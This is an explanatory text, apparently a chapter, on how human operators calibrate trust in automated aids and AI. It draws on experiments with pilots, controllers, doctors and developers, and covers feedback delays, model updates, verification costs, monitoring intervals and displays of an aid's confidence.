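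Scielzo and Lin measured trust in an aid across four missions. The aid was accurate throughout one mission and inaccurate throughout another. In the other two, its accuracy changed after three emitters, getting worse in one and better in the other. Trust averaged 3.8 in the two missions that began well and 2.4 in the two that began badly, with no significant difference within either pair. They conclude that early accuracy anchored trust and that later changes did not significantly shift it. Trust seemed to reset with each new mission.

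The evidence for anchoring is weaker than it looks. Only two emitters followed each change, and the researchers compared averages for whole missions, which would hide a late shift. Trust updated by a slow delta rule would also have changed little after two emitters, even with no special attachment to first impressions. The paper also describes its design inconsistently. In the text, the third mission starts well and the fourth is bad throughout, but in the table of conditions, the third is bad throughout and the fourth starts with two accurate results. The trust ratings fit the text better, but a replication would help, preferably by researchers who do not work for CAE, the simulation company that funded the study.

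### Late, partial and missing feedback

All these rules depend on the operator finding out whether the aid was right. The students classifying ships found out within seconds, even when they had rejected the advice. But a controller who turns an aircraft because of a "conflict" label never learns whether the two aircraft would have come too close, and a lawyer may learn that a clause was defective only when a client ends up in court.

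When results arrive late, an operator can't learn that reliability has changed until the first results from after the change come in, however quickly she learns from each one. If results arrive 20 cases late and reliability has dropped to 50%, she will on average accept ten wrong outputs before she sees any evidence of the drop. Partial feedback slows learning proportionally, so an operator who checks one case in ten, chosen at random, needs ten times as many cases to learn as much.

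Errors that never come to light do more damage, because an operator may count them as successes. If she assumes that an output is right unless she hears otherwise, the aid's reliability will appear to be

1 − d(1 − r)

where r is its true reliability and d is the share of its errors that she hears about. If she hears about one in five, a fall from 90% to 50% looks like a fall from 98% to 90%. The aid that is wrong half the time now seems as good as it really was before the change.

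Distrust can also cut off the feedback that would correct it. An operator who turns off an aid after a bad week won't see it recover, whereas one who trusts a failing aid still encounters its errors. In 2001, the organisational researchers Jerker Denrell and James March called this asymmetry the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove and afterwards wouldn't sit on a cold one either.

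In an experiment by Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, reported in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, participants used an aid's recommendations to decide whether images contained more blue or more orange, in a ratio of 51 to 49. Over 300 trials, the aid's reliability either rose from 50% to 100% or fell from 100% to 50%, in five equal steps. Participants received no feedback on whether they or the aid had been right.

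Trust fell in both groups. It lagged behind the aid's decline, and it kept falling as the aid improved. Participants' accuracy still rose with the improving aid's, which suggests that they used its advice at least some of the time. In a second experiment, 49 people started with an aid that was right 70% of the time. Its accuracy reached 100% in the fourth block of 50 trials and stayed there. Their trust rose until that block and then levelled off.

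Rittenberg and colleagues suggest that trust may not recover from a very poor start. The lack of feedback probably contributed, because participants could judge the aid only by how often it agreed with them. If a participant is right on 70% of images alone, and her errors are independent of the aid's, she will agree with a 50% accurate aid half the time and with a perfect aid 70% of the time, so even the perfect aid will seem wrong on three images in ten. This can't be the whole explanation, because the people whose aid started at 70% accuracy had no feedback either, and their trust rose. But the researchers recruited that group separately, and it trusted its aid less in the first block than the other group did, even though its aid was better, so the comparison doesn't establish that 70% is a safe starting point.

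### Updates that move the errors

A software update can suddenly change an aid's reliability. Even if overall reliability stays the same or improves, the update can shift errors to cases where the operator has learned not to expect them.

Suppose, varying the controller's case, that an aid labels 100 pairs of aircraft, 80 in settled weather and 20 near storms. The old version is right on all 80 settled pairs and 10 of the storm pairs. The controller accepts its labels in settled weather and works out the storm pairs herself with 90% accuracy, so she gets 98 right. An update then corrects all the storm errors but introduces six new ones in settled weather, which raises the aid's accuracy from 90% to 94%. If the controller keeps her old habits, her score falls from 98 to 92, and she would now do better to accept every label. An operator who tracked only the aid's overall accuracy would see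 that it had improved and would have no reason to change how she worked.

In a second 2019 paper, *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Gagan Bansal and colleagues measured an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. In the example above, that is 84 out of 90, or 93%. In their experiments, people who had learned when to trust an AI could perform worse after an update that made it more accurate, if the new version failed where the old one had been dependable. The researchers proposed training each new version with an extra penalty for errors on cases the old version got right. This usually reduces accuracy somewhat, so a developer has to decide whether preserving users' existing knowledge is worth the loss. It is more likely to be worth it for a hospital's trained staff than for people who have never used the product.

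Jessica Echterhoff and colleagues later found the same problem in language models. *MUSCLE* (2024) showed that updating a base model made some previously correct answers wrong, even when developers adapted the old and new versions to a task in the same way. For one update of Meta's Llama model, their training method reduced these reversals by up to 40%, which still leaves most of them. A user can't tell in advance which answers will change.

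An update can also reveal that users had misjudged the earlier version's reliability. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4% in three months. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime. When they tried composite numbers, they found that the earlier version had called almost every number prime and the later one almost every number composite, so neither could do the task reliably. A user who had checked the earlier version only on primes would have wrongly concluded that it was highly reliable, and could not have corrected that mistake without different test cases.

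If the provider announces an update, the operator can become less certain of the aid before she sees any errors. Suppose she has seen 400 cases, and the aid was right in 90% of them. If she gives them all full weight, five errors in the next ten cases lower her estimate only to 89%. If she treats the old record as worth ten cases, because the new version may behave differently, the same results lower it to 70%. This keeps the old estimate as a starting point but lets new evidence change it quickly. She should do it separately for each kind of case she has learned to treat differently. If the provider replaces the model without saying so, she has to infer from the errors alone that her old record no longer applies.

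## How closely to monitor and when to verify

An operator has to decide how often to monitor an aid and whether to verify a particular output before acting on it. Routine monitoring means looking at the aid periodically for signs that something has changed, as the controller does when she glances at the mode indicator. Monitoring and verification both take time from other work, so an operator can do too much of either.

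### When a check is worth its cost

A simple rule is to verify an output when

(1 − r)dL > c

Here r is the aid's reliability in present conditions, d is the chance that the check finds an error if there is one, L is the loss from an undetected error, and c is the cost of checking. The left side is the expected loss that the check prevents.

Suppose a language model drafts a memo for a lawyer. Looking up a cited case takes 1 minute and exposes 80% of wrong citations, and a wrong citation that gets through takes 60 minutes to fix. If 95% of the model's citations are correct, each check saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 60 = 2.4 minutes, which is more than the minute it takes. If 99% are correct, each check saves only about half a minute, which is less than it takes. Checking breaks even when the proportion of correct citations is 1 − 1/(0.8 × 60), or about 98%.

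A missed conflict could kill people. Under the rule, a loss that large justifies checking every label, but the controller doesn't have time. She can still use the rule to decide what to check first, by comparing labels on (1 − r)dL/c, the loss prevented per minute of checking. A label near a storm is ten times as likely to be wrong as one in settled weather, so she should check it first even if that takes three times as long because she has to call the pilot.

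The rule assumes that checking never does harm, but an operator who checks will sometimes reject advice that was right. If a is the chance of rejecting a correct output after checking it, and M is the loss when that happens, the condition becomes

(1 − r)dL > c + raM

If the lawyer wrongly strikes out 5% of the good citations they check, and replacing each one takes 20 minutes, the break-even reliability falls from about 98% to 96%. False rejections can outnumber corrections, as they did when clinicians read knee scans with an AI's advice.

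A check that draws on the same faulty source as the aid is useless, however large the potential loss. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* plotted the ship's position on paper every hour, but they took the coordinates from the receiver that had lost its signal, so d was close to zero for that fault. They would have done better to check the position less often but against Loran-C.

The rule also leaves out what the operator learns from checking. Each check gives her evidence about r as well as about the output, and without checks she may never find out that the aid has become less reliable. She therefore has a reason to verify a few outputs at random even when the rule favors accepting them all.

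### How often to look

Routine monitoring needs a different calculation, because the operator is choosing an interval between looks. Suppose that failures arrive at random at a rate λ, that each one does harm v per minute until she notices it, and that each look costs k and always reveals a failure. If she looks every T minutes, a failure lasts T/2 minutes on average before she sees it. Her total cost per minute is

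k/T + λvT/2

which is lowest when

T = √(2k/λv)

If the controller's aid fails once every eight hours, each minute of undetected failure adds ten minutes to her work, and checking the aid takes two seconds, she should check it about every 1.8 minutes. If the aid fails only a quarter as often, she should check it about every 3.6 minutes. An operator who checks a more reliable aid less often, and so takes longer to notice when it fails, may therefore be dividing her attention sensibly.

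One look at the instruments doesn't always reveal a failure. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on detecting failures, describes a 1968 simulator study of pilots on final approach. When the autopilot simply stopped controlling the aircraft, pilots missed 39 of 216 failures. When it made the aircraft drift slowly, they missed 5 of 216 and noticed in about 7 seconds instead of 16. After an autopilot stops working, the instruments may not change until wind disturbs the aircraft, so an operator watching for odd behaviour has nothing to see until then.

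### Constant and variable reliability

The best-known evidence that people monitor reliable automation too little is in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). An earlier account of the main experiment, in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), gives much of the detail. Twenty-four people used a joystick to keep a target centred, moved fuel between an aircraft's tanks, and supervised an automated system that watched four gauges. Sixteen times every ten minutes, a gauge went out of range. The automation usually detected and corrected this. When it didn't, the person had ten seconds to notice and press a key before the gauge reset itself.

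For half the participants, the automation's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of every 16 malfunctions for some of them and 9 of every 16 for the others. For the remaining participants, reliability alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. Over the experiment, people whose automation varied in reliability detected about 82% of the malfunctions it missed, while people whose automation was constant detected about 33%. The difference was statistically significant from the second ten-minute block onwards.

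In the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the automation off. The constant-reliability group then detected more malfunctions than before but fewer than the other group, although both groups had done equally well by hand during practice.

The team's explanation was that people using unchanging automation decide early how good it is and stop questioning that view. Participants whose automation missed seven malfunctions in every ten minutes detected them no better than those whose automation missed two. The first group had plenty of evidence that their aid was poor, but it seems not to have changed how they monitored. This result is hard to explain if people simply trust a good aid too much.

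The effect occurred only when people had other tasks competing for their attention. In a second experiment, people who only had to watch the gauges detected failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability varied. Gawron also describes research in which people with the same two competing tasks detected 70% of engine malfunctions when they monitored the engines themselves, but fewer than 40% when they supervised automation that did the monitoring.

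How much a competing task interferes with monitoring also depends on the kind of task. In experiments by Christopher Wickens and Colin Kessel, mental arithmetic made people worse at detecting failures in an automatically controlled system, while a second tracking task did not. The reverse was true for people controlling the system by hand. By analogy, the controller would be more likely to miss a failure of her aid while calculating two aircraft's closing speed than while entering a routine instruction.

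### Whether missed failures prove complacency

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki (2000) objected that missed failures don't prove complacency. An operator with several tasks can't watch all of them at once, so she will miss some brief events even if she divides her attention perfectly. On their view, she is complacent only if she looks less often than the optimal rate, and an experimenter can't tell whether she does without working out that rate. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an aviation consultancy's article on accident investigation, quotes their warning that the word serves "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals".

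The gauge experiment supports the objection. Each missed malfunction lasted ten seconds. Someone who looked at the gauges every 12 seconds, and noticed every malfunction in progress, would catch about 83% of them, while someone who looked every 30 seconds would catch 33%. Whether 30 seconds is too long depends on how much looking more often would hurt performance on the other two tasks. The experimenters had told participants to focus on those tasks, so looking at the gauges twice a minute could be a reasonable way to follow their instructions.

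People in the variable-reliability group detected far more failures without doing significantly worse at tracking or fuel management, which suggests that the others could have checked the automation more often with little harm to those tasks. But with 24 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest decline on those tasks, and nobody had specified how serious a missed malfunction was compared with a tracking error.

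Bagheri and Jamieson tried to supply the missing standard in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. They assigned penalties to different ways of dividing attention in the same kind of flight task, found the strategy with the lowest penalty, and compared it with earlier participants' behaviour. The best strategy was the same whatever the automation's reliability. That would follow, for example, if the penalty for a miss were so high that people should always look often enough to catch every one. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than people in other conditions, but they improved over time. If growing trust had made them complacent, they should have got worse. They did detect poorly, but the model gives reason to doubt the usual explanation that complacency was the cause.

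Researchers can now use eye tracking to measure where people look, instead of inferring it from missed failures. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 participants supervised three automated displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable, and spread their attention almost equally. If errors on each display did equal harm until noticed, the formula for T implies that participants should have directed about 47% of their looks at the least reliable display, 33% at the middle one and 19% at the most reliable. Equal attention is inefficient, but it isn't complacency in the ordinary sense, because they watched the most reliable display more than it needed.

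Participants in that study also failed to notice the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. A false alarm draws the operator's attention, but she finds a miss only if she was already looking. An employer who judges an aid by operators' reports will therefore tend to underestimate how often it misses events relative to how often it gives false alarms.

The clearest evidence that people check too little comes from experiments in which the researchers know exactly what a full check requires. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, had 24 people run a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. A specific set of readings would confirm or refute each diagnosis. Participants looked at too few of these readings, and those who followed a wrong diagnosis had tended to check least. This design avoids Moray and Inagaki's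 main complaint, but its standard is demanding, because by the rule for verification, skipping part of a check can be sensible if the aid is usually right and the check is slow.

People can look at the right evidence and still miss an aid's error. In 2012 experiments by Manzey and colleagues, some people who accepted a wrong diagnosis had called up the information that contradicted it. They had either discounted it or looked without taking it in. An employer who logs only which screens a person opened would count these as proper checks.

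People may check advice more effectively if they help produce it. Gawron describes an experiment in which 30 maritime students diagnosed faults with one of two aids. One required them to enter readings from the affected systems, and the other was fully automatic. Both aids gave the same advice, but students with the automatic one took more wrong actions. Entering readings takes time, so the method suits infrequent, serious decisions better than labels that arrive every few seconds.

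Poor monitoring can begin almost at once. Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues (2020), in *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control*, studied 91 university students in a desktop driving simulator. Some supervised automation that steered and controlled speed, and were told to correct any errors. All the students also did a memory task on a laptop to one side. The automation was programmed to drive into a fallen tree after about a minute and a stalled motorcycle a minute later. Students who supervised it looked away from the road more than students who drove themselves, and more often failed to respond to the obstacles. Long experience of reliable automation can't explain the difference, because the drive lasted less than three minutes. The memory task awarded points and sounded a beep after each wrong answer, which probably made it hard to ignore.

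### When the automation fails only once

Participants in the gauge experiment saw dozens of failures, but many operators go months without seeing one. To imitate these conditions, some researchers let the automation work perfectly until it makes a single error. Each participant then provides only one detection or miss, so these experiments need many people.

In *Detecting a Single Automation Failure*, Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues (2021) used a simulated air traffic control task with an aid that detected and resolved conflicts. They told participants how reliable to expect the aid to be, and changed this for some of them during the task. The aid missed just one conflict. Participants were more likely to notice the miss when they expected low reliability than when they expected high reliability. They had seen no earlier failures, so the difference came from what the researchers had told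 them. This supports telling a controller before a storm that her aid is about to become less reliable, even if she has never seen it make an error.

Researchers at the University of Western Australia then tested whether a simple aid could help people catch a more automated aid's errors. They gave 192 people a similar air traffic task. The simple aid highlighted aircraft that were in conflict or would come close to it, and the person had to resolve the conflict. The more automated aid resolved conflicts itself. The comparison below is with people who had only the more automated aid and saw it fail.

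| Aids provided | What failed | Change in the share who missed the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Only the more automated aid | 8 points lower |
| Both | Both aids | 15 points higher |
| Simple aid only | The simple aid | 42 points higher |

When the highlighting still worked, people also noticed the failure 23.6 seconds sooner. When the highlighting failed, they did worse because they had relied on it to show them where to look. They apparently assumed that an aircraft pair without highlighting was safe enough to ignore.

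Whether to provide both aids depends on how often they fail together. If q is the chance that the simple aid also fails when the more automated one does, adding the simple aid reduces misses when 8(1 − q) > 15q, so q must be below about 35%. Two programs that use the same radar feed and the same method of predicting flight paths could easily fail together more often than that. The threshold is rough, because an eight-point difference amounts to only about four people if the four groups were of equal size. The need for independence is better established. The alarm on the *Royal Majesty* stayed silent for lack of it once both devices were using dead reckoning.

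### Pilots checking a diversion planner

In most of these experiments, checking means glancing at a display. Sadler, Battiste and colleagues studied a slower kind of verification in *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*. NASA was developing a planner to help ground staff choose where to send an aircraft that couldn't land at its destination. Twelve airline pilots each handled six scenarios with six aircraft to divert, under time pressure.

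The planner always recommended an airport and runway. In some scenarios it also gave the probability of landing at the first attempt, and in others it added the reasons for that figure. The best option had a success probability of at least 80% for half the aircraft and between 40% and 65% for the rest. The researchers counted a recommendation as verified if the pilot opened the airport's weather report or approach charts, and separately recorded whether the pilot looked into other airports.

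| Information shown | Aircraft's risk | Verified the recommendation | Explored other airports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | Low | 62% | 74% |
| Recommendation only | High | 65% | 73% |
| With a probability, with or without reasons | Low | 28–34% | 37–38% |
| With a probability, with or without reasons | High | 41–44% | 76–78% |

Pilots verified much more when the planner gave no probability. According to the study's abstract, they also verified more when risk was high, but the overall difference (49% against 43%) was not statistically significant. Risk had a clear effect on how often they explored alternatives, as they were about twice as likely to consider another airport when the planner showed a high risk as when it showed a low one.

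This fits the verification rule if pilots accepted the planner's risk estimate but doubted that it had found the best airport. Comparing other airports might settle that doubt, but opening the weather report again would do little. Pilots also had less to gain from finding a better airport when the recommended one was already likely to succeed. Giving reasons along with the probability made almost no difference to either kind of check, so pilots seem to have used the number and paid little attention to the reasons.

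The study can't show whether the pilots were right to check less, because the planner's recommendation was always the best available by its own calculation. A pilot who never verified anything would have done just as well. To tell justified trust from overreliance, the researchers would have needed to include some wrong recommendations and see whether pilots still caught them when the screen showed a reassuring probability.

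The pilots also complained about how many menus they had to open to find the weather and charts, and many wanted this information shown alongside the recommendation, which would lower c in the rule. A designer who wants people to verify more often may achieve more by cutting the time a check takes from a minute to ten seconds than by urging them to be careful.

### Doctors and programmers checking AI advice

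Recent experiments have given professionals wrong advice, which the NASA study did not. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases and advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. If the three altered cases account for the whole difference, scores on those cases were about 23 points lower on average. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to assess its output critically, so general warnings did not fully protect them.

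Specialists can also abandon their own correct judgements. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2025) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in images, before and after seeing an AI's estimate. The AI improved their results overall, but in 7% of cases wrong advice led them to overturn a correct assessment. Time pressure didn't make this happen more often, though it seemed to make the errors larger.

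A hospital can decide how much checking each case receives instead of leaving it to the individual. In Sweden's MASAI trial of breast cancer screening, which included more than 100,000 women, two radiologists read every mammogram in the standard group. In the other group, an AI scored each mammogram for risk, and normally only those with the highest score went to a second radiologist. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported that the AI group required 44% fewer readings, and that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in that group, compared with 5.0 in the standard group. Follow-up results published in 2026 showed 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women appearing between screenings in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group, so the fewer readings did not seem to have led to more missed cancers. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, and the effect of those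 marks can't be separated from that of concentrating second readings on high-risk cases.

In software development, checking an aid's output can take up much of the time the aid saves. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 tasks that 16 developers did in projects they knew well. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Afterwards, they still believed AI had made them about 20% faster. People who misjudge the time involved that badly can't apply the verification rule accurately, even if they know roughly how often the aid is wrong.

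Those results come from early-2025 tools. METR reported in February 2026 that newer tools had probably made developers faster, but the gain was hard to measure because many developers were by then unwilling to work without AI.

The verification rule compares checking an output with accepting it unchecked, but a person can also choose not to use the aid. If a developer must review every suggestion and can use only 44% of them, each usable suggestion has to save at least about 2.3 times as long as a review takes (1/0.44) to make up for the time spent reviewing. If a review takes ten minutes, that is about 23 minutes, so a developer who could write the code in 15 minutes would do better to write it herself.

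## Confidence displays and warnings from the aid itself

The rule for verifying an output depends on r, the chance that the output is right. An operator can estimate r from the weather or from the aid's record, but some aids can also calculate and display it. A controller can read the number at a glance, whereas calling a pilot may take her a minute. The number helps only if it is informative and she responds to it sensibly, and experiments have found problems with both.

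### Ways to show doubt

The most direct way for an aid to show its confidence is to attach a probability to each output, such as "conflict, 70%". A designer might calculate this by varying the aid's assumptions about wind and routes and counting how often the output stays the same, or by looking up how often similar outputs have been right.

A continuous reliability display shows how well the automation can handle current conditions, whether or not it has just produced an answer. This suits automation that acts all the time, such as a car's self-steering system.

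A flag marks a missing or unfamiliar input, as the letters SOL and DR did on the *Royal Majesty*'s receiver. A program can easily detect that a signal has disappeared. It is much harder to detect that a contract is unlike the ones a model learned from, because somebody has to decide how different is too different, and users will soon ignore a flag that appears on every slightly unusual document. Users also have to work out for themselves how much worse the flagged output is likely to be.

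Researchers call an aid transparent if its display shows how it works or explains why it gave its advice. An air traffic control aid might display "No conflict: both aircraft stay 12 miles apart on their planned routes." The controller can't learn from this how often the aid is right, but she does know to check whether the pilots intend to keep to those routes. The explanation helps only if it describes what the aid actually computed and she knows enough to spot the weak step.

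### A calibrated display that doesn't help

Like trust, stated confidence needs both calibration and resolution. About 80% of the outputs marked 80% should be right, and stated confidence should be clearly higher on right outputs than on wrong ones. The table compares three possible displays for the controller's labels near storms. As before, both pilots keep to plan in 70% of pairs, and the aid is right on 95% of these. In the other 30%, one pilot turns, and the aid is right on 45%.

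| Display | Confidence shown, both keep to plan | Confidence shown, a pilot turns | Average on right labels | Average on wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Case by case | 95% | 45% | 87% | 54% |
| Overconfident | 99% | 75% | 95% | 79% |

The constant display is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help the controller decide which labels to reject. The overconfident display is badly calibrated, but it is more useful to a controller who has learned that "75%" means less than half. A designer could also rescale its figures using the aid's record. Rescaling wouldn't make the constant display useful, because every label would still have the same figure.

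Calibration matters most for a new user, who would believe the 75% and accept labels that are wrong more often than right. Flags and explanations have no percentage to calibrate, but they need resolution too, because a flag is only a distraction if errors are just as common without it.

### Wrong advice about ice

The best-known experiment on a confidence display came out of a project to help pilots who fly into ice, which changes how an aircraft handles. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes a survey in which 93% of 386 regional airline pilots said they detected ice mainly by looking for it, although they can't see the tailplane from the cockpit. The project's aid used a neural network, a program that learns patterns from data, to estimate the effect of ice from how the aircraft responded to its controls.

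The pilot also needs to know where the ice is. If ice makes the wing stall (abruptly lose lift), the pilot should lower the nose. If the tailplane stalls, the pilot should pull back and retract the flaps. A pilot who misdiagnoses the stall will therefore make it worse by responding to the wrong one.

Sarter and Schroeder tested what happens when an icing aid is wrong. Twenty-seven commercial pilots each flew 20 approaches in a moving simulator, eight with ice on the wing, eight with ice on the tailplane and four with none. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that told them what to do. The displays were right 70% of the time.

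Right information improved performance, and wrong information left pilots worse off than those with no aid. In one set of results that Bragg and colleagues report, the stall rate was 30% without an aid, 18% with right information and 89% with wrong information. If those rates held across all encounters with ice, an aid that was right 70% of the time would lead to stalls in

0.7 × 18% + 0.3 × 89% = 39%

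of them, so the pilots would be safer without it. The aid would have to be right about 83% of the time to break even. If pilots could recognise the wrong information and fall back on their own judgement, the rate would be about 22%. The calculation is rough, partly because Bragg and colleagues don't say which of the two displays the stall rates describe.

Wrong information did the most damage when it came as a command and when the icing condition was unfamiliar. A pilot with a status display still has to choose a response and may notice in doing so that the diagnosis doesn't fit, but a command removes that step. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays are better for high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues make an exception for emergencies such as a stall, where responding immediately may be worth the risk of sometimes responding wrongly.

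### The trend display

A pilot who knows only that an aid is right 70% of the time can't tell which of its outputs are wrong. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a motion-base simulator with a neural-network aid that helped them detect and handle ice. Fifteen were told only the aid's overall reliability. The other fifteen had a continually updated display of its current confidence.

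Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, calls this a confidence trend display because it showed the aid's recent confidence as well as its current level. A pilot could see whether confidence was high, low or variable. The history might help because a sudden drop from high to low is a reason to be more cautious about the aid's advice from a minute ago than if confidence had been steady.

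Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely, and they were more likely to reverse their first response when that response wasn't working. These reversals probably explain some of the difference in stalls, since a pilot who has treated tailplane ice as wing ice can recover only by doing the opposite. The display may have helped by reminding pilots that the diagnosis was uncertain.

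However, many of the pilots reported a crude strategy of rejecting all low-confidence advice, including advice that was right (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*). When there are only two possible responses, this improves accuracy only if low-confidence advice is wrong more than half the time. If it is right 60% of the time, a pilot who always does the opposite will be right 40% of the time. A pilot who sees only a confidence level, without a percentage, can't know whether the advice is more likely to be right or wrong.

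The experiment also had only two groups, so it couldn't separate the effect of the history from that of the current reading. A third group that saw only the current reading would have shown whether the history was worth the space on the screen.

### A reliability level or a last-minute warning

An aid can show its reliability all the time or warn only when it is about to fail. *Human Automation Coordination* (Hopkins, 2019), a University of Toronto master's thesis, compared the two in a driving simulator. The car controlled its own speed and steering while drivers could do another task on a tablet. One display was a takeover request, which warned drivers six seconds before a failure. The other continuously showed the automation's reliability as a numbered level. Hopkins also tested drivers with no display.

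Some failures were predictable from a cue outside the car, and others came without one. When failures were predictable, drivers put their hands on the wheel sooner and had greater situation awareness. In these cases, they also appeared to take over sooner and handle the car better afterwards with the reliability display than with the takeover request. Both displays were better than none.

When a predictable failure is coming, a falling reliability level gives the driver a reason to look up and find the cause. The takeover request leaves only six seconds for this. When nothing on the road hints at a failure, the driver depends entirely on what the car can detect about itself. The experiment favored the takeover request in these cases, because the request came six seconds before failures that no driver could have foreseen. A real car would often have no basis for such a warning. If a sensor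 fails without warning, the car can alert the driver only after the failure has begun.

### Which probability to show

A detection aid has several accuracy figures, and they can differ widely. In the National Research Council's example, a warning system caught 99.9% of hazards and stayed silent in 94.1% of safe cases, but only about one in sixty of its alarms signaled a real hazard.

The first of these figures is the hit rate and the second is the correct rejection rate. The one in sixty is a predictive value, the chance that a particular output is right. The operator needs predictive values to decide what to do, and she can't calculate them from the hit rate and correct rejection rate without knowing how common hazards are.

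In *Not all information is equal*, Du, Huang and Yang (2019) tested whether this matters in practice. Sixty people used a joystick to keep a drifting circle centred while looking for a person in photographs from four drones. An imperfect detector sounded an alert when it found a threat. Participants could see only one task at a time, so checking the photographs meant neglecting the circle.

Participants who received predictive values or the detector's overall accuracy relied on the detector more appropriately and scored higher than those who received hit and correct rejection rates. The researchers had expected predictive values to work best because they are specific and ready to use. Overall accuracy is less specific, but it also needs no conversion. Makers of medical tests and software often advertise hit rates, which this experiment suggests are the worst figures to give an operator.

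Where the display shows an aid's reliability may also matter. Du and colleagues describe an experiment by Heather Neyedli, Justin Hollands and Greg Jamieson (2011) in which people used an aid to tell friendly soldiers from hostile ones. People relied on the aid more appropriately when the display combined the aid's identification with its reliability than when it showed the two separately.

No format for showing confidence is best for every case. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt, 2026), 104 people answered customers' emails by choosing from eight prepared replies ranked by an AI. Half the participants saw a decimal score beside each reply, and the others saw a traffic light. For two of the ten emails, the AI ranked the right reply second.

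| AI's score for its wrong first choice | AI's score for the right reply | Traffic lights | Right with decimals | Right with traffic lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.24 | Yellow, red | 96% | 84% |
| 0.57 | 0.43 | Yellow, yellow | 66% | 88% |

The red light seems to have discouraged some people from choosing the right reply. When both lights were yellow, people had to read the two replies and decide, whereas the decimals still showed one reply ahead of the other. A designer who chooses where yellow turns to red is therefore also deciding which alternatives users will consider. The evidence is thin, though, because two emails can differ in many ways, and the groups also differed significantly on a third email for reasons the researchers couldn't explain.

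### When people respond to confidence without doing better

People usually notice an aid's stated confidence and act on it. *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (Spain and Bliss) describes an experiment in which 41 students saw a simulated radar image for one second, read an aid's estimate of the chance that it contained a target, and then decided for themselves whether it did. The estimates were accurate, so 75% of the images marked 75% contained a target.

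With clear images, students reported a target in about 77% of the images marked 75%, 52% of those marked 50% and 34% of those marked 25%. They matched their answers to the odds, when they should usually have chosen the likelier answer. The averages imply that they were right on about 70% of the images marked 75%, but they would have been right on 75% if they had reported a target every time. Always answering "no target" on the images marked 25% would likewise have been right more often than they were.

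Students reported a target in 63% of the empty images marked 75%, but in only 26% of those marked 25%. Spain and Bliss treat this increase in false alarms as a drawback of the display. Some increase is reasonable, though, because a person who wants to be right as often as possible should need less evidence to report a target when targets are common.

The students also responded differently to the same confidence level depending on what they had been told about the aid. The experimenters told half of them that their aid was highly advanced and the other half that theirs was obsolete. When the images were poor and the aid was 75% confident, students reported more targets with the "advanced" aid, although the two aids gave identical information.

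In Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment, 131 students chose between two plans for sending uncrewed vehicles on missions, with advice that was right 75% of the time. For about half the students, the advice was marked "somewhat" or "highly" confident. When it was marked "somewhat" confident, these students rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the right advice, took longer and found the work harder. Overall, they did no better than students who saw no confidence rating.

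*Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems* (Price, 2012), a Clemson University dissertation, reports a similar result for consumers' decisions about prescription drug plans. Price displayed the aid's confidence in many formats, including numbers, bars, pie charts, colours and cartoon faces. None changed trust or performance compared with no display. Earlier studies had often compared displays only with each other, without a no-display control group.

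One reason for these results may be that a confidence figure is useful only if it changes what the user should do. If an aid's low-confidence advice is right 65% of the time and its high-confidence advice 85%, a user who would be right 60% of the time alone should accept both. Rejecting the low-confidence advice would lead to more mistakes. The figure helps when some outputs are less reliable than the user's own judgement, or when the user can check the doubtful ones. In 2020, Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy found that showing an AI's confidence improved the calibration of people's trust but not their joint decisions. They suggested that people also need knowledge that the AI lacks.

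### Explanations

Transparency did help in Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment. Every student completed 100 missions with little information about the advice and 100 with much more, including which environmental factors the aid had taken into account and their predicted effects on each plan. With the fuller display, students used the advice more accurately, decided faster, found the work less demanding and trusted the aid more.

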